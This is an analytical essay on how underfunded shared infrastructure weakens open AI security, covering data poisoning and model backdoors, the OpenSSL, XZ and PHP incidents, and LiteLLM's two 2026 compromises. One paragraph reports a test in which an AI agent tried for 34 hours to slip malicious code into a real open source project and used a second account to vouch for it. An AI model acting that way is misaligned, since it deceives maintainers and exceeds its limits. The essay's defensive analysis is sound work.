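# Underfunded shared infrastructure as a security weakness in open AI

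## What open AI development is built on and who maintains it

Open AI development is the building of AI systems from models, data and code that anyone may download, use and change. Nearly all projects rely on shared infrastructure, meaning the datasets, tokenizers, code libraries, package registries and model hubs that many projects use and none owns alone. Ordinary software has relied on shared parts for decades, and some of the most heavily used turned out to have very few maintainers. This gained wide attention with the discovery of a severe flaw in the logging library Log4j in 2021 and of hidden malicious code in the compression tool XZ Utils in 2024. *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) treats both as examples of what neglected maintenance can lead to. It is less clear whether open AI has the same weakness, and even less clear whether a shortage of money and staff makes its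 shared parts insecure.

### The parts behind one small project

A developer at a retailer might want a model to sort customers' e-mails but be unable to afford to train a language model from scratch. She can instead download one whose weights, the numbers adjusted during training, are free to use. She then trains it further on a few thousand of the retailer's own messages, a much cheaper step called fine-tuning.

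Open AI development relies on shared training data. A language model first learns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Many developers start with data from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages in bulk and gives the copies away. Developers of image models have relied on LAION, another nonprofit, which published a dataset of five billion images paired with text.

The tokenizer, which turns text into the numbered units a language model reads and writes, comes in the same download as the weights. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that the two have to be distributed together because they must share a vocabulary. The tokenizer's files come from whoever released the model, often a large company. The library that runs them usually comes from Hugging Face, which also operates the most popular site for sharing open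 models.

For training, she installs libraries. PyTorch does the underlying arithmetic and belongs to the PyTorch Foundation, a nonprofit body within the Linux Foundation. The PyTorch Foundation now hosts six projects, according to its *Driving the Future of Open Source AI*, including vLLM, which serves finished models to users, and Safetensors, a file format for weights. Companies and universities support the foundation as members. In one 2026 announcement, it welcomed five new Silver members and four Associates, one of which was Carnegie Mellon University. Transformers, a Hugging Face library built on PyTorch, holds the definitions of several hundred model designs. Developers and their automated systems install it more than 3 million times a day, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025). The developer may install it without choosing it herself. If she picks Unsloth, a fine-tuning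 tool from a start-up, Transformers is installed as a dependency, a component that other software needs to work. Hugging Face's *Transformers* documentation describes the library as the pivot between training tools and serving tools. This is convenient, but it also means that a fault in the library would affect both.

People can use llama.cpp to run language models on ordinary office computers. Its history shows how quickly the maintenance of a project can change. Georgi Gerganov, a programmer, started it in March 2023 and founded a small company around it that June with money from two investors. In February 2026, he and the core team became employees of Hugging Face. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examined 7,681 accepted changes to the project and found that unaffiliated individuals wrote about 65% of them in the earliest quarters and about 30% by 2026.

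She gets all the Python libraries from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a package registry, which is a public service for downloading code. The nonprofit Python Software Foundation runs PyPI. GitHub, a Microsoft company, runs npm, the registry for JavaScript, and the software firm Sonatype runs Maven Central for Java. The model came from the Hugging Face Hub, a model hub, which does for models and datasets what a registry does for code. When Nvidia's chief executive announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face, he put the Hub's holdings at more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*).

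Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, observe that what looks like a spontaneous gift economy often depends on sponsorships and salaries. Paid people work on most of the parts named so far. Volunteers are more common among the small libraries that the big ones need. A developer installs these indirectly, as dependencies of other components, and is unlikely to know their names. Many have a single maintainer, who reviews changes, fixes the code and publishes releases.

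Cesarano and Monperrus have tried to measure how much software an AI system depends on. They sort this software into four layers. Data acquisition tools collect, clean and tokenize data, model training tools turn the data into weights, and model inference tools run the trained model. The fourth layer is a substrate that the other three share, such as operating systems, build systems and monitoring tools. For each role in each layer, they picked at least one open source project with documented production use, for a total of 48. These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and tracing the full dependency chain yields 11,508 packages. Together this comes to roughly 392 million lines of code, of which the 48 projects themselves account for 82.6 million, or about a fifth. A retailer sorting e-mail would need only a fraction of this stack, and the selection is one of many possible ones. However,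 the count leaves out indirect dependencies of the C and C++ components, so it is probably too low for this particular stack.

### Why free use leaves the bill to others

These parts attract less money than they are worth mainly because anyone may use them without paying. Suppose a thorough security review of a library costs $50,000 and would spare each of 1,000 companies $500 in expected losses. The review is worth $500,000 to the companies together, ten times its price. But a company that paid for it alone would be $49,500 worse off, while one that waited for somebody else to pay would get the benefit for nothing, which economists call free riding. So each company has a reason to wait, and the review may never happen.

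The argument also predicts that a company will pay for the work if it alone stands to gain more than $50,000, even if others benefit for free. Something like this seems to happen in llama.cpp, where companies contribute more when the work favours their own products. Lee and colleagues looked at who wrote the code for 69 families of models that the software can run. The companies and institutes that had made the models contributed a median of zero changes and 6.7% of the work overall, while the core team and people of unknown affiliation did most of it. But by 2026 Nvidia's engineers were writing about half of the changes to Vulkan support, a part of llama.cpp meant to work on any maker's graphics chips, and one of their additions works only on Nvidia's. Companies do put money into such a project, but it may still not cover the dull work of review and repair, from which no single company gains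 much.

Registries and hubs suffer from overuse as well as undersupply. A library costs nothing extra when one more person uses it, but every download from a registry uses bandwidth, storage and somebody's attention. The tragedy of the commons, in which each herder has reason to overgraze a shared pasture, fits this problem fairly well. In a joint letter, Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025), eight organisations that run or support registries wrote that a few organisations carry most of the costs while the overwhelming majority of large users contribute nothing. They added that companies' automated systems often download the same files repeatedly without keeping a copy. A follow-up, OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), projects over 10 trillion downloads from the major registries in 2026. In it, the operators say they depend on donated infrastructure,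 small paid teams and unpaid volunteers.

These appeals for money come from the organizations that would receive it. Their most precise cost estimate is "millions of dollars per year", and the 2025 letter acknowledges that the situation was not yet a crisis. The free-rider argument does not depend on these appeals, and it shows that shared parts will tend to get less upkeep than their users would jointly want to buy. It does not show that the missing upkeep is security work or that attackers get in because of it.

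### Three kinds of harm

Discussions of AI supply-chain security often run together harms that have little in common beyond the route by which they arrive.

In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker spreads malicious code through a component or service that users trust, for instance by publishing an altered release of a popular library. The code runs on the user's machine and can do whatever that user can do. Ultralytics, a company that publishes widely used image-recognition models, suffered such an attack in December 2024. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) recounts that the attackers exploited a flaw that let them publish releases under the project's name. These releases secretly used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Developers noticed that the package on PyPI did not match the public source code, and other projects that depended on it found the miner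 independently. Model files can carry malicious code too, since pickle, a format long used for weights, can run code when a file is opened.

Data poisoning works quite differently. Here the attacker places material in training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The result may be a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen; the input that sets it off is the trigger. The retailer's model might sort every e-mail correctly except those containing a certain odd phrase, which it would always mark as harmless. No hostile program runs at any point, so a scanner that looks for malicious code has nothing to find. The damage comes through the model's answers, and it grows with what people let those answers control. ("Backdoor" also has an older use for hidden behaviour in ordinary code, as in XZ Utils.)

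The last harm is loss of the service itself. This can happen without an attacker, as when a registry goes down, a hub removes a dataset, or an operator runs out of money. The developer's files remain sound, but she cannot rebuild her system or fetch a security fix until the service returns or she finds a copy elsewhere.

Funding affects outages most directly, because an operator that cannot pay for servers or for someone on call at night will have them. It helps against malicious code by giving people time to review changes, protect passwords and remove bad packages. It helps least against data poisoning. A dataset project with twice the staff could check more of its sources, but nobody has a dependable way to recognise every poisoned document.

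### What a reader can check in code, and in a model

Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artifacts from trained ones. A program is symbolic because people wrote its logic down, so a competent reader can work out what it will do or compare two versions line by line. A model's weights are a trained artifact, billions of numbers that encode behaviour without any written logic. Testing can show how the model responds to the inputs someone thought to try, but it is little help in finding behaviour set off by a trigger the testers don't know about.

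Rebuilding a model to verify it fails as well. With ordinary software, an independent party can in principle compile the published source code and check that the result is identical to what the project distributes. If it differs, someone may have tampered with it. But two runs of the same training procedure end with different weights even without tampering. Computers round off after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order varies from run to run across the thousands of small processors in a graphics chip. These differences compound over millions of steps. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can confirm that a model arrived unaltered from its publisher, but not how the publisher made it. Signed records of the training process help somewhat, but an attacker inside the training cluster could obtain a valid signature for a poisoned model.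 Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking the repeatable steps, such as data cleaning and file conversion, by rerunning them and comparing the results, which would at least confine the doubt to the training run.

A person can open a dataset and read it, but datasets are too large to read in full, and a poisoned document may look like any other. Often developers don't release the dataset at all. *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons*, a statement from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, notes that when developers publish weights without disclosing the training data, users have only a limited ability to find or fix vulnerabilities. Developers' own discussions support this. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 753 posts about security from Hugging Face and GitHub and sorted them into 32 kinds of issue and 24 kinds of solution. Software problems usually had a fix, but fixes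 for problems with models and data were scarce and often indirect.

Being able to inspect source code helps only if somebody does it, and few people will read 11,508 packages. Hiring more reviewers would help with the code, but it would not make a model's weights understandable.

### Three questions for every case

Judging whether a component repeats the pattern known from open source software requires knowing how much depends on it, who pays for it, and whether a lack of money or staff is a documented cause of its weakness.

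Download counts and lists of dependent projects show roughly what open AI development is built on, though automated systems inflate the download counts. Identifying who maintains it is harder and requires searching sponsor lists and employment records, which don't always give an answer. Lee and colleagues could not establish an affiliation for the people behind 30% of the model-support work in llama.cpp.

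The third is the hardest. Domenech Burin, who works for the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public funder of open source software, points out that nobody can observe the same project both with and without funding. She therefore compares funded projects with a weighted blend of similar unfunded ones. But she measures activity, such as the number of changes and releases, which does not necessarily show that a project is secure.

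*Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior*, a DevOps.com article on a survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, reports that paid maintainers were 55% more likely to follow recognised security practices. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024) cites a similar association between the number of a project's funding sources and its security practices. These simple comparisons can mislead, because funding may improve security practices, but careful, well-run projects may also find it easier to attract funding. The literature review in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) also cites a finding that donations do not consistently lead to more development.

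After an attack, reporters can be too quick to blame understaffing when they find that the component had one tired maintainer. Open Source Security (2025) found that about half of the 13,000 most downloaded npm packages have only one maintainer, so about half of the compromised packages in that group would have a lone maintainer even if staffing had no effect on security. Investigators can also overlook understaffing if they trace an attack to a stolen password and don't ask why nobody had time to replace it. Short of an experiment, the most convincing evidence is a record from before the attack showing that someone knew of the weakness and roughly how to fix it, but lacked the time or money to do so.

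## OpenSSL, XZ Utils and PHP: critical software kept up by a few people

The idea that critical software can have too few maintainers comes largely from ordinary open source projects. The records are unusually good for OpenSSL, XZ Utils and PHP because the people in charge publicly described their staffing and funding.

### OpenSSL and the Heartbleed flaw

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts traffic between computers, and in 2014 most web servers used it for secure connections. On 7 April that year its developers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords or the server's private keys. Netcraft, a company that surveys the web, estimated that about half a million trusted websites were vulnerable.

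The mistake was small. OpenSSL accepted a message's stated length without checking it against the actual length. A doctoral student had contributed the code, and Stephen Henson, a member of the OpenSSL team, reviewed it, missed the error and added the code on New Year's Eve 2011. The error remained in released versions for two years.

Henson was the only person working on OpenSSL full time. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that handled the project's money, described the foundation's finances a few days after the disclosure in *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride* (2014). Donations usually came to about $2,000 a year. The rest of the foundation's income came from support contracts and consulting, and its total income had never exceeded $1 million in a year. The contracts paid for specific work, and few customers ordered a review of old code. Marquess thought the project needed at least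 six full-time people.

There is no proof that OpenSSL would have fixed the flaw with more money, because nobody had recorded it before 2014. But the way it was found suggests that funding might have helped. Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found it while auditing the code, and engineers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently. Both were doing paid work that OpenSSL could hardly afford. However, wealthy companies had also used the library for two years without noticing the flaw. Developers of the operating system OpenBSD blamed the project's habits more than its budget. They started their own version, LibreSSL, and deleted tens of thousands of lines of code that they considered obsolete or badly written.

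Within weeks of Heartbleed, 13 technology companies pledged $100,000 a year each for three years, or $3.9 million in total, to a new Core Infrastructure Initiative at the Linux Foundation. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and also funded other projects. OpenSSL published a roadmap and a policy for handling security reports, and began to require a second team member's review of every change. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) compares the project before and after Heartbleed. By the end of 2016, its developers were making three times as many changes per month, had simplified the code considerably and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Walden concludes that a low count of known vulnerabilities may only mean that nobody is looking for them. Because the money, the new rules and the public embarrassment all came at the same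 time, the study cannot separate their effects.

### XZ Utils and the helpful stranger

XZ Utils is a set of tools for compressing files. Nearly every Linux system includes it, and on some systems the program that handles remote logins indirectly loads the XZ Utils library. For years Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, maintained it mostly alone and without pay.

In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch, and went on to contribute useful work. Russ Cox (2024) reconstructed what happened next in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*. In the spring of 2022 other accounts began to complain on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should let somebody else take over. These accounts had almost no history elsewhere, and investigators suspect they belonged to the same operation. In June, Collin replied that long-term mental health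 problems had limited what he could do, and reminded the critics that XZ was an "unpaid hobby project". He added that Jia Tan might take on a larger role. By March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

Two releases of XZ Utils in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on affected machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it by chance. While measuring a database's performance, he noticed that logins to his test machine took about half a second longer than they should, and he investigated. He published his findings on 29 March. The releases had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but few of the stable versions that most servers run.

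Collin's 2022 message publicly showed, nearly two years before the attack succeeded, that the only maintainer of XZ Utils was short of time and unwell. Most incidents lack this sort of evidence. The accounts pressuring him used his situation as their argument. A salary might have allowed him to keep up with the work, or to share it with someone he had chosen.

But money might have made no difference, or even helped the attacker. Jia Tan offered skilled work for free, and by 2023 a funder looking for someone to support at XZ would have seen a productive developer who seemed to deserve a grant. Domenech Burin's measures of activity would have shown a neglected project recovering. Google already gave XZ a free automated testing service, and Jia Tan changed its settings in 2023, apparently to keep it from detecting the backdoor.

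Funding for specific safeguards could have helped XZ Utils. Part of the malicious code was in the packaged releases but not in the public repository, so an independent comparison of the two might have exposed it. A second maintainer with the time and authority to question the first could have asked about the difference. A general grant to the project would not necessarily have paid for the comparison or the second maintainer.

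### PHP and the outages of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers. About 69% of websites whose server-side language is known use it, according to early November figures cited in *Personal protection and open source maintenance as AI speeds up vulnerability discovery* (anoni.net community, 2026). On 21 October 2026, the project fixed two flaws that could let an attacker take over a server without logging in. Krebs (2026), in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, reports that the flaws affected all web servers running PHP 5.4 or later.

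Many of the outages that week were deliberate. News of the flaws had leaked on 20 October, before the patches were ready. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that funds much of the language's development, moved the release forward by a day, according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026). It did not publish at once because distributors were still packaging the fix. Meanwhile, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) reports that several governments and companies such as Nintendo took services offline. The Dutch national cyber security centre also took its own site down, according to *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Without a Global Internet Outage* (EconoTimes, 2026).

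The web security company Cloudflare counted millions of attempted attacks, and on 26 October CISA listed both flaws as exploited. But Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged at the end of the month that website owners had largely avoided a wave of mass hacks. Volunteers deserve some of the credit, including Ondřej Surý, who helps maintain PHP software packages and sped up distribution of the fixes, according to Hindustan Times' *Ondřej Surý* (2026).

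The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) acknowledges that PHP's developers had known about part of the problem for two years. In 2024 the Sovereign Tech Agency paid for the language's first external security audit in years. A developer under contract to the foundation noticed the first signs of one of the flaws while fixing an issue the auditors had reported. Someone worked out a theoretical attack, but no one found a practical way to carry it out, and problems with a clear impact took priority.

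The security team drafted several fixes and disliked all of them. One would have broken existing programs, another might have created a new way to crash servers, and another required changes to a great many third-party extensions. The team worked by consensus and could not agree. The few people who knew that part of PHP well had many other duties, so work stopped and started for months. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP, reported a working attack with the same root cause, and OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day. Krebs quotes researchers at the security firm Wiz, who wrote that building the attack had been near the limit of what people could do and that AI models had made it much easier. The repair then became the top priority, and the release came ten weeks later.

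The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the team's decision-making and its lack of resources. This comes closer than OpenSSL or XZ to a documented link between understaffing and a particular flaw, because developers suspected the weakness and had candidate fixes well before anyone exploited it. The foundation has an interest in blaming a lack of money, since the same post asks for more, but it also admits to bad decisions, which doesn't help its appeal and makes its account easier to believe. It is harder to say how much faster PHP would have fixed the flaw with more money. More engineers could have built and tested the competing fixes in parallel, but they would still have had to agree on one. The speed of the work after 11 August suggests that proof of the danger mattered at least as much as staffing. However, the foundation says that several people could work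 on the problem full time only because of its funding, so the effects of proof and staffing are hard to separate.

PHP is much better off than OpenSSL was in 2014. The PHP Foundation (2026) reports that it raised $730,534 in 2025, 7% more than the year before, although from substantially fewer sponsors. It deliberately spent about $139,000 more than it received after fees, to keep its developers. Its contractors wrote roughly 42% of the changes to PHP's core. Its executive director, Elizabeth Barron, told Reuters that by October 2026 it had one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time (*PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says*, 2026). PHP's security team is separate from the foundation and includes both volunteers and developers whom the foundation pays.

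The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, used the episode to argue for funding. Its post *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) says that critical systems like PHP depend on a few volunteers working in their free time, and that corporations should contribute both money and people. The EFF thinks this has become more urgent because AI models have made vulnerabilities easy to find. Researchers and companies filed 13,000 new CVEs, the numbered public records of vulnerabilities, in October, about 3% of all those filed since 1988.

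The anoni.net community points out some weaknesses in the EFF's case. CVEs vary widely in severity, and part of the increase in their number comes from organisations cataloguing more flaws and adding old ones. By late October 2026, CISA had added 272 flaws to its list of exploited ones that year, about three for every thousand new CVEs. The EFF also doesn't give any amounts or say how to raise the money. Its description of volunteers working in their free time doesn't quite fit PHP, where paid developers already do much of the work.

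The call for people as well as money does fit PHP, which was short of developers who understood its memory management. A company can't supply such developers within a few weeks by donating money, but an engineer whose employer lets them work on PHP for several years might become one. Neither money nor engineers would do much for websites whose owners don't install updates. The project no longer fixes PHP 8.1 or anything older, and a researcher quoted by Greig estimates that roughly half of all PHP websites run older versions.

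### How many maintainers there are, and how much they have to do

Representative figures on maintainer numbers are harder to find than anecdotes about single maintainers. *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that almost half of critical open source projects have at most two maintainers, who earn little for the work. This roughly agrees with Open Source Security's figures for npm. Both results depend on which projects count as critical and who counts as a maintainer. PHP would look safe by this measure because it has far more than two contributors, but only a few of them could repair the part that failed.

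About 60% of the roughly 400 maintainers Tidelift surveyed in 2024 were unpaid. This is the usual figure for pay, but the true share could be lower, because Tidelift sells paid maintenance and maintainers who feel badly treated may be more inclined to answer such a survey.

The evidence that the workload is growing is better. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team published 15 CVEs between July and mid-October and closed 106 other reports that were duplicates, described no vulnerability or could not be reproduced. Someone had to examine each of those closed reports, about seven for every CVE, and a backlog remained. Barron told Reuters that PHP was receiving nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year earlier but had far fewer than twice as many contributors to review them.

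Carter's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* summarises a 2026 Linux Foundation survey of 234 open source contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that a quarter of submitted code changes are low-quality AI output, rising to 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors. In those large projects, 64% of maintainers said that AI-assisted submissions had made reviews longer, and burnout had replaced code quality as their main worry. Solo maintainers and small teams more often gained time from AI.

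These are estimates from memory, and the large-project figures come from only part of a small sample. If they are right, the extra work falls most heavily on prominent projects with many contributors and less on little-known ones like XZ Utils, which complicates the usual story. The problem may also change quickly. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) gives the example of curl, a tool for transferring data. Its lead developer said in 2025 that worthless AI-written vulnerability reports were overwhelming the project. By April 2026 these had stopped, and he was instead receiving more and more good reports, nearly all written with AI. Good reports are welcome, but somebody has to fix the flaws they describe.

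Six authors writing for the technology policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, argue more generally that AI has made code easy to write and submit, but a trusted person still has to decide whether it belongs in the official version. Better models might improve the submissions without reducing their number. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports that the authors also point to uneven funding. The Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, home of Log4j, took in $2.4 million. The comparison is a little unfair because the Linux Foundation also runs conferences and training, but it shows that a large total for open source can leave important projects with little. The authors acknowledge that numbers for the whole ecosystem are hard to collect, so they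 rely more on reasoning than on measurement.

Reviewers may also face deliberate pressure from AI agents. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, with safeguards switched off, in which an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open source project and used a second account to vouch for it. A bystander recognised the code as malicious and the maintainer refused it. Still, an agent can now attempt in a day and a half something similar to the XZ campaign, which required people to keep up a pretence for more than two years.

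### Severe flaws in well-funded software

Rich companies also have many such flaws, which suggests that a shortage of money is not the main cause. Six weeks before Heartbleed was disclosed, Apple fixed an error in its own encryption code. A single repeated line had made iPhones skip a check that they were connected to the right server. The error had been there for well over a year, although Apple could have afforded more reviewers. In October 2026, Krebs reported that Microsoft had patched more than 1,400 security flaws.

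As with XZ, attackers put a backdoor into a network management product from the US software company SolarWinds, even though SolarWinds had paying customers and paid developers. The security firm FireEye discovered the backdoor in 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own systems. Up to 18,000 customers had installed it through an ordinary update.

OpenSSL continued to have severe flaws after its funding improved. In November 2022, the project fixed two high-severity flaws in code first released the year before, when it already had paid developers and compulsory review. It fixed them a little over a year after release, compared with more than two years for Heartbleed.

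Counting flaws is therefore a poor way to compare rich and poor projects, especially as richer projects usually put more effort into finding them. Repair time for known flaws is probably more informative. Large companies can also be slow to make repairs. Google's security researchers normally give a software maker 90 days before they publish a flaw, partly because some makers used to leave reports unanswered for much longer. PHP took about two years from the first signs to the fix, but for most of that time its developers had only a suspicion, and nobody outside the project was holding them to a deadline.

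## LiteLLM: an AI library compromised twice in 2026

LiteLLM is an open source Python library and server that gives programs a single interface to many AI models. It translates requests into the format that each provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, expects, so a developer can switch models without rewriting her program. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026 and again in October. The two compromises are a good test of whether underfunding explains such attacks, because LiteLLM has a company and paid engineers, while XZ Utils had one unpaid maintainer when an attacker targeted it.

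### What LiteLLM does and who pays for it

Many organisations run LiteLLM as a gateway, a server that forwards all their requests to AI models, keeps logs and enforces budgets. The gateway must hold a key for each provider's service. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that this puts an organisation's most valuable AI keys in one place. A thief could use them to run models at the owner's expense, and the same machine may hold passwords for databases and cloud accounts.

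*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) calls LiteLLM the most popular open source gateway for language models. The security firm Wiz scanned about 3,000 publicly accessible installations, and nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key. BerriAI, the start-up that maintains LiteLLM, could ship safer default settings, but it can't make other organisations secure their own servers.

Developers and automated systems install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* on the March attack. Some developers get it without choosing it, because tools for building AI agents install it as an indirect dependency.

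BerriAI, which publishes under the name LiteLLM, came out of the start-up programme Y Combinator in 2023. It gives the library away and sells an enterprise version, so its customers pay for much of the maintenance. This is sounder than relying on donations of $2,000 a year, but it also gives the company a reason to put features that win customers ahead of checks that few of them will notice.

### The March compromise

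The March attack reached LiteLLM through Trivy, an open source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. On 19 March 2026 attackers began distributing malicious versions of Trivy. The security company Trend Micro attributes the campaign to a criminal group called TeamPCP, which also compromised Checkmarx's scanner, KICS. The group used credentials stolen from one project's users to break into the next.

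Aqua had dealt with a related intrusion about three weeks earlier. It replaced its credentials then, but not all at once, and later acknowledged that the attackers might have captured some of the new ones during the changeover.

BerriAI ran the Trivy scanner in its build system, the automated service that tests code and prepares releases. *Security Townhall Updates*, by BerriAI's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), describes three weaknesses that exposed LiteLLM. All build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read credentials that only the publishing step needed. Those credentials were long-lived, so a thief could use them later from elsewhere. BerriAI had also not pinned Trivy to a specific version, and the build picked up the malicious one. The attackers obtained BerriAI's publishing token for PyPI and apparently uploaded their own releases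 without going through the build system.

The attackers published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 at 10:52, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. Both versions searched the user's machine for passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers. BerriAI's official container image, a packaged copy of the gateway, was unaffected because the company had pinned the dependencies inside it. BerriAI had not pinned the tool it used to check the product.

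At 11:48 the malware overloaded and crashed a machine at FutureSearch, an AI company, and an engineer there raised the alarm. Integrity360 reports that the attackers then flooded the public discussion of the discovery with spam and used stolen maintainer accounts to close it. BerriAI's staff therefore had to respond to the attack while the attackers controlled some of their accounts.

### How long the March releases were available

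LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, which would mean that PyPI blocked the releases at around 11:19. PyPI puts it at 2 hours and 32 minutes, until about 13:11.

PyPI's figure is much more likely to be right. PyPI received its first user report at about 11:58, 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and shortly after FutureSearch's discovery. If BerriAI were right, PyPI would have blocked the releases almost half an hour before FutureSearch noticed anything.

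The download figures also fit the longer period. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two malicious versions. LiteLLM usually gets about 1,700 installs per minute, so 40 minutes would normally bring only 68,000 installs across all versions. In 152 minutes there would normally be about 258,000, and 119,000 is 46% of that. This matches PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of installs take the newest version instead of a pinned one. BerriAI does not explain how it arrived at 40 minutes, and in the same notice it warns everyone who installed LiteLLM without a pinned version before 16:00 UTC. By then, BerriAI had worked with PyPI to delete the packages.

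However, the 119,000 downloads are not a count of victims, since automated systems inflate the figure and security companies download packages to scan them. A single download can also reach many machines if a company builds it into an image and copies the image to all its servers. The count mainly shows how fast a bad release of a popular package spreads, even when users report it within an hour and a half.

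### The October compromise

The October attack began with a mistake on 27 May 2026, when someone at BerriAI published a configuration file containing the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental tool that AI agents used to propose changes to the company's code. Jensen and Wang (2026) write in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the company soon noticed, removed the file from view and identified the exposed keys as needing revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

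On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform and found a token for GitHub, where BerriAI keeps its code. The agents only needed to propose changes, but the token belonged to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation and carried all of that owner's powers, so the attacker now controlled every repository. The same day, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attacker collected the tokens of two engineers with maintainer privileges. The attacker also searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI providers' services.

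On 21 October the attacker tried to make the release system fetch LiteLLM's code from a lookalike repository. They could not get the change approved, because few people were allowed to approve changes there, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.

BerriAI normally required one engineer to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve it. Earlier that week, to publish bug fixes more often, the company had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

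Version 1.107.0, which stole credentials and installed a backdoor, reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC, or 4:40 a.m. in California. An outside researcher reported the attack at 12:06, but BerriAI's staff learned of it only shortly before 13:00. PyPI quarantined the release at 13:23, about an hour and three quarters after it appeared. The attacker had also replaced the official container image, which had been a safe way to install LiteLLM in March. The malicious images remained available until 14:20, partly because BerriAI had to wake the people who could remove them. Customers running the private enterprise release were unaffected.

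Ten days later, Neely (2026) pointed out in a commentary, *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, that nobody knew how many systems had installed the October version. If users installed LiteLLM at the same rate as in March, and the same share took the newest version, PyPI would have served roughly 70,000 to 90,000 copies. This crude estimate leaves out the container images.

### Why the March reforms did not stop the October attack

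After the first attack, BerriAI replaced its credentials, pinned more of its build tools and rebuilt its release system with a separate environment for each stage. It brought in Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, to investigate, and Veria Labs to audit the code. It also started paying outsiders who reported serious vulnerabilities, and it credits one of these reports with revealing a flaw in how the gateway checked keys.

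The publishing reforms mostly guarded against an outsider with a stolen token. BerriAI adopted trusted publishing, which replaces a stored token with short-lived credentials tied to a project's build system, and began signing its container images so that users could check where they came from. In October, though, the attacker took over the build system. LiteLLM acknowledged that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious release. Trusted publishing could not detect the intrusion because the request came from the authorised build system. The signature was also valid, but it showed only which system had produced the files.

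Jensen and Wang mostly blame the unrevoked key and the token's excessive powers. They concede that the normal approval rule would probably not have stopped the attack, since someone with an owner's token could have relaxed or removed it. They think the attacker used the two engineers' tokens to draw less attention. The company's controls were not really independent, because one person's account could override them. On the day of the attack, the company had written that the attacker needed to defeat several independent controls, but it later warned that some of its early statements were inaccurate or incomplete.

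BerriAI's first response in October was to remove every member from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account and start revoking every token it had, whether or not the attacker was likely to have seen it. This should deal with any other forgotten keys from before the attack, but not with keys leaked later.

Some later changes are less clearly related to what went wrong. On 15 November the company began signing container images without a stored signing key. This protects against key theft, but the October attacker had the release system do the signing and might have obtained a valid signature either way. LiteLLM's *Release cadence changes and an LTS version pilot* (2026) announces a move of regular releases from Saturday to Tuesday morning, when more staff are presumably at work. It also announces a one-month trial of a version with long-term support, which could suit users who don't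 want a new release every week.

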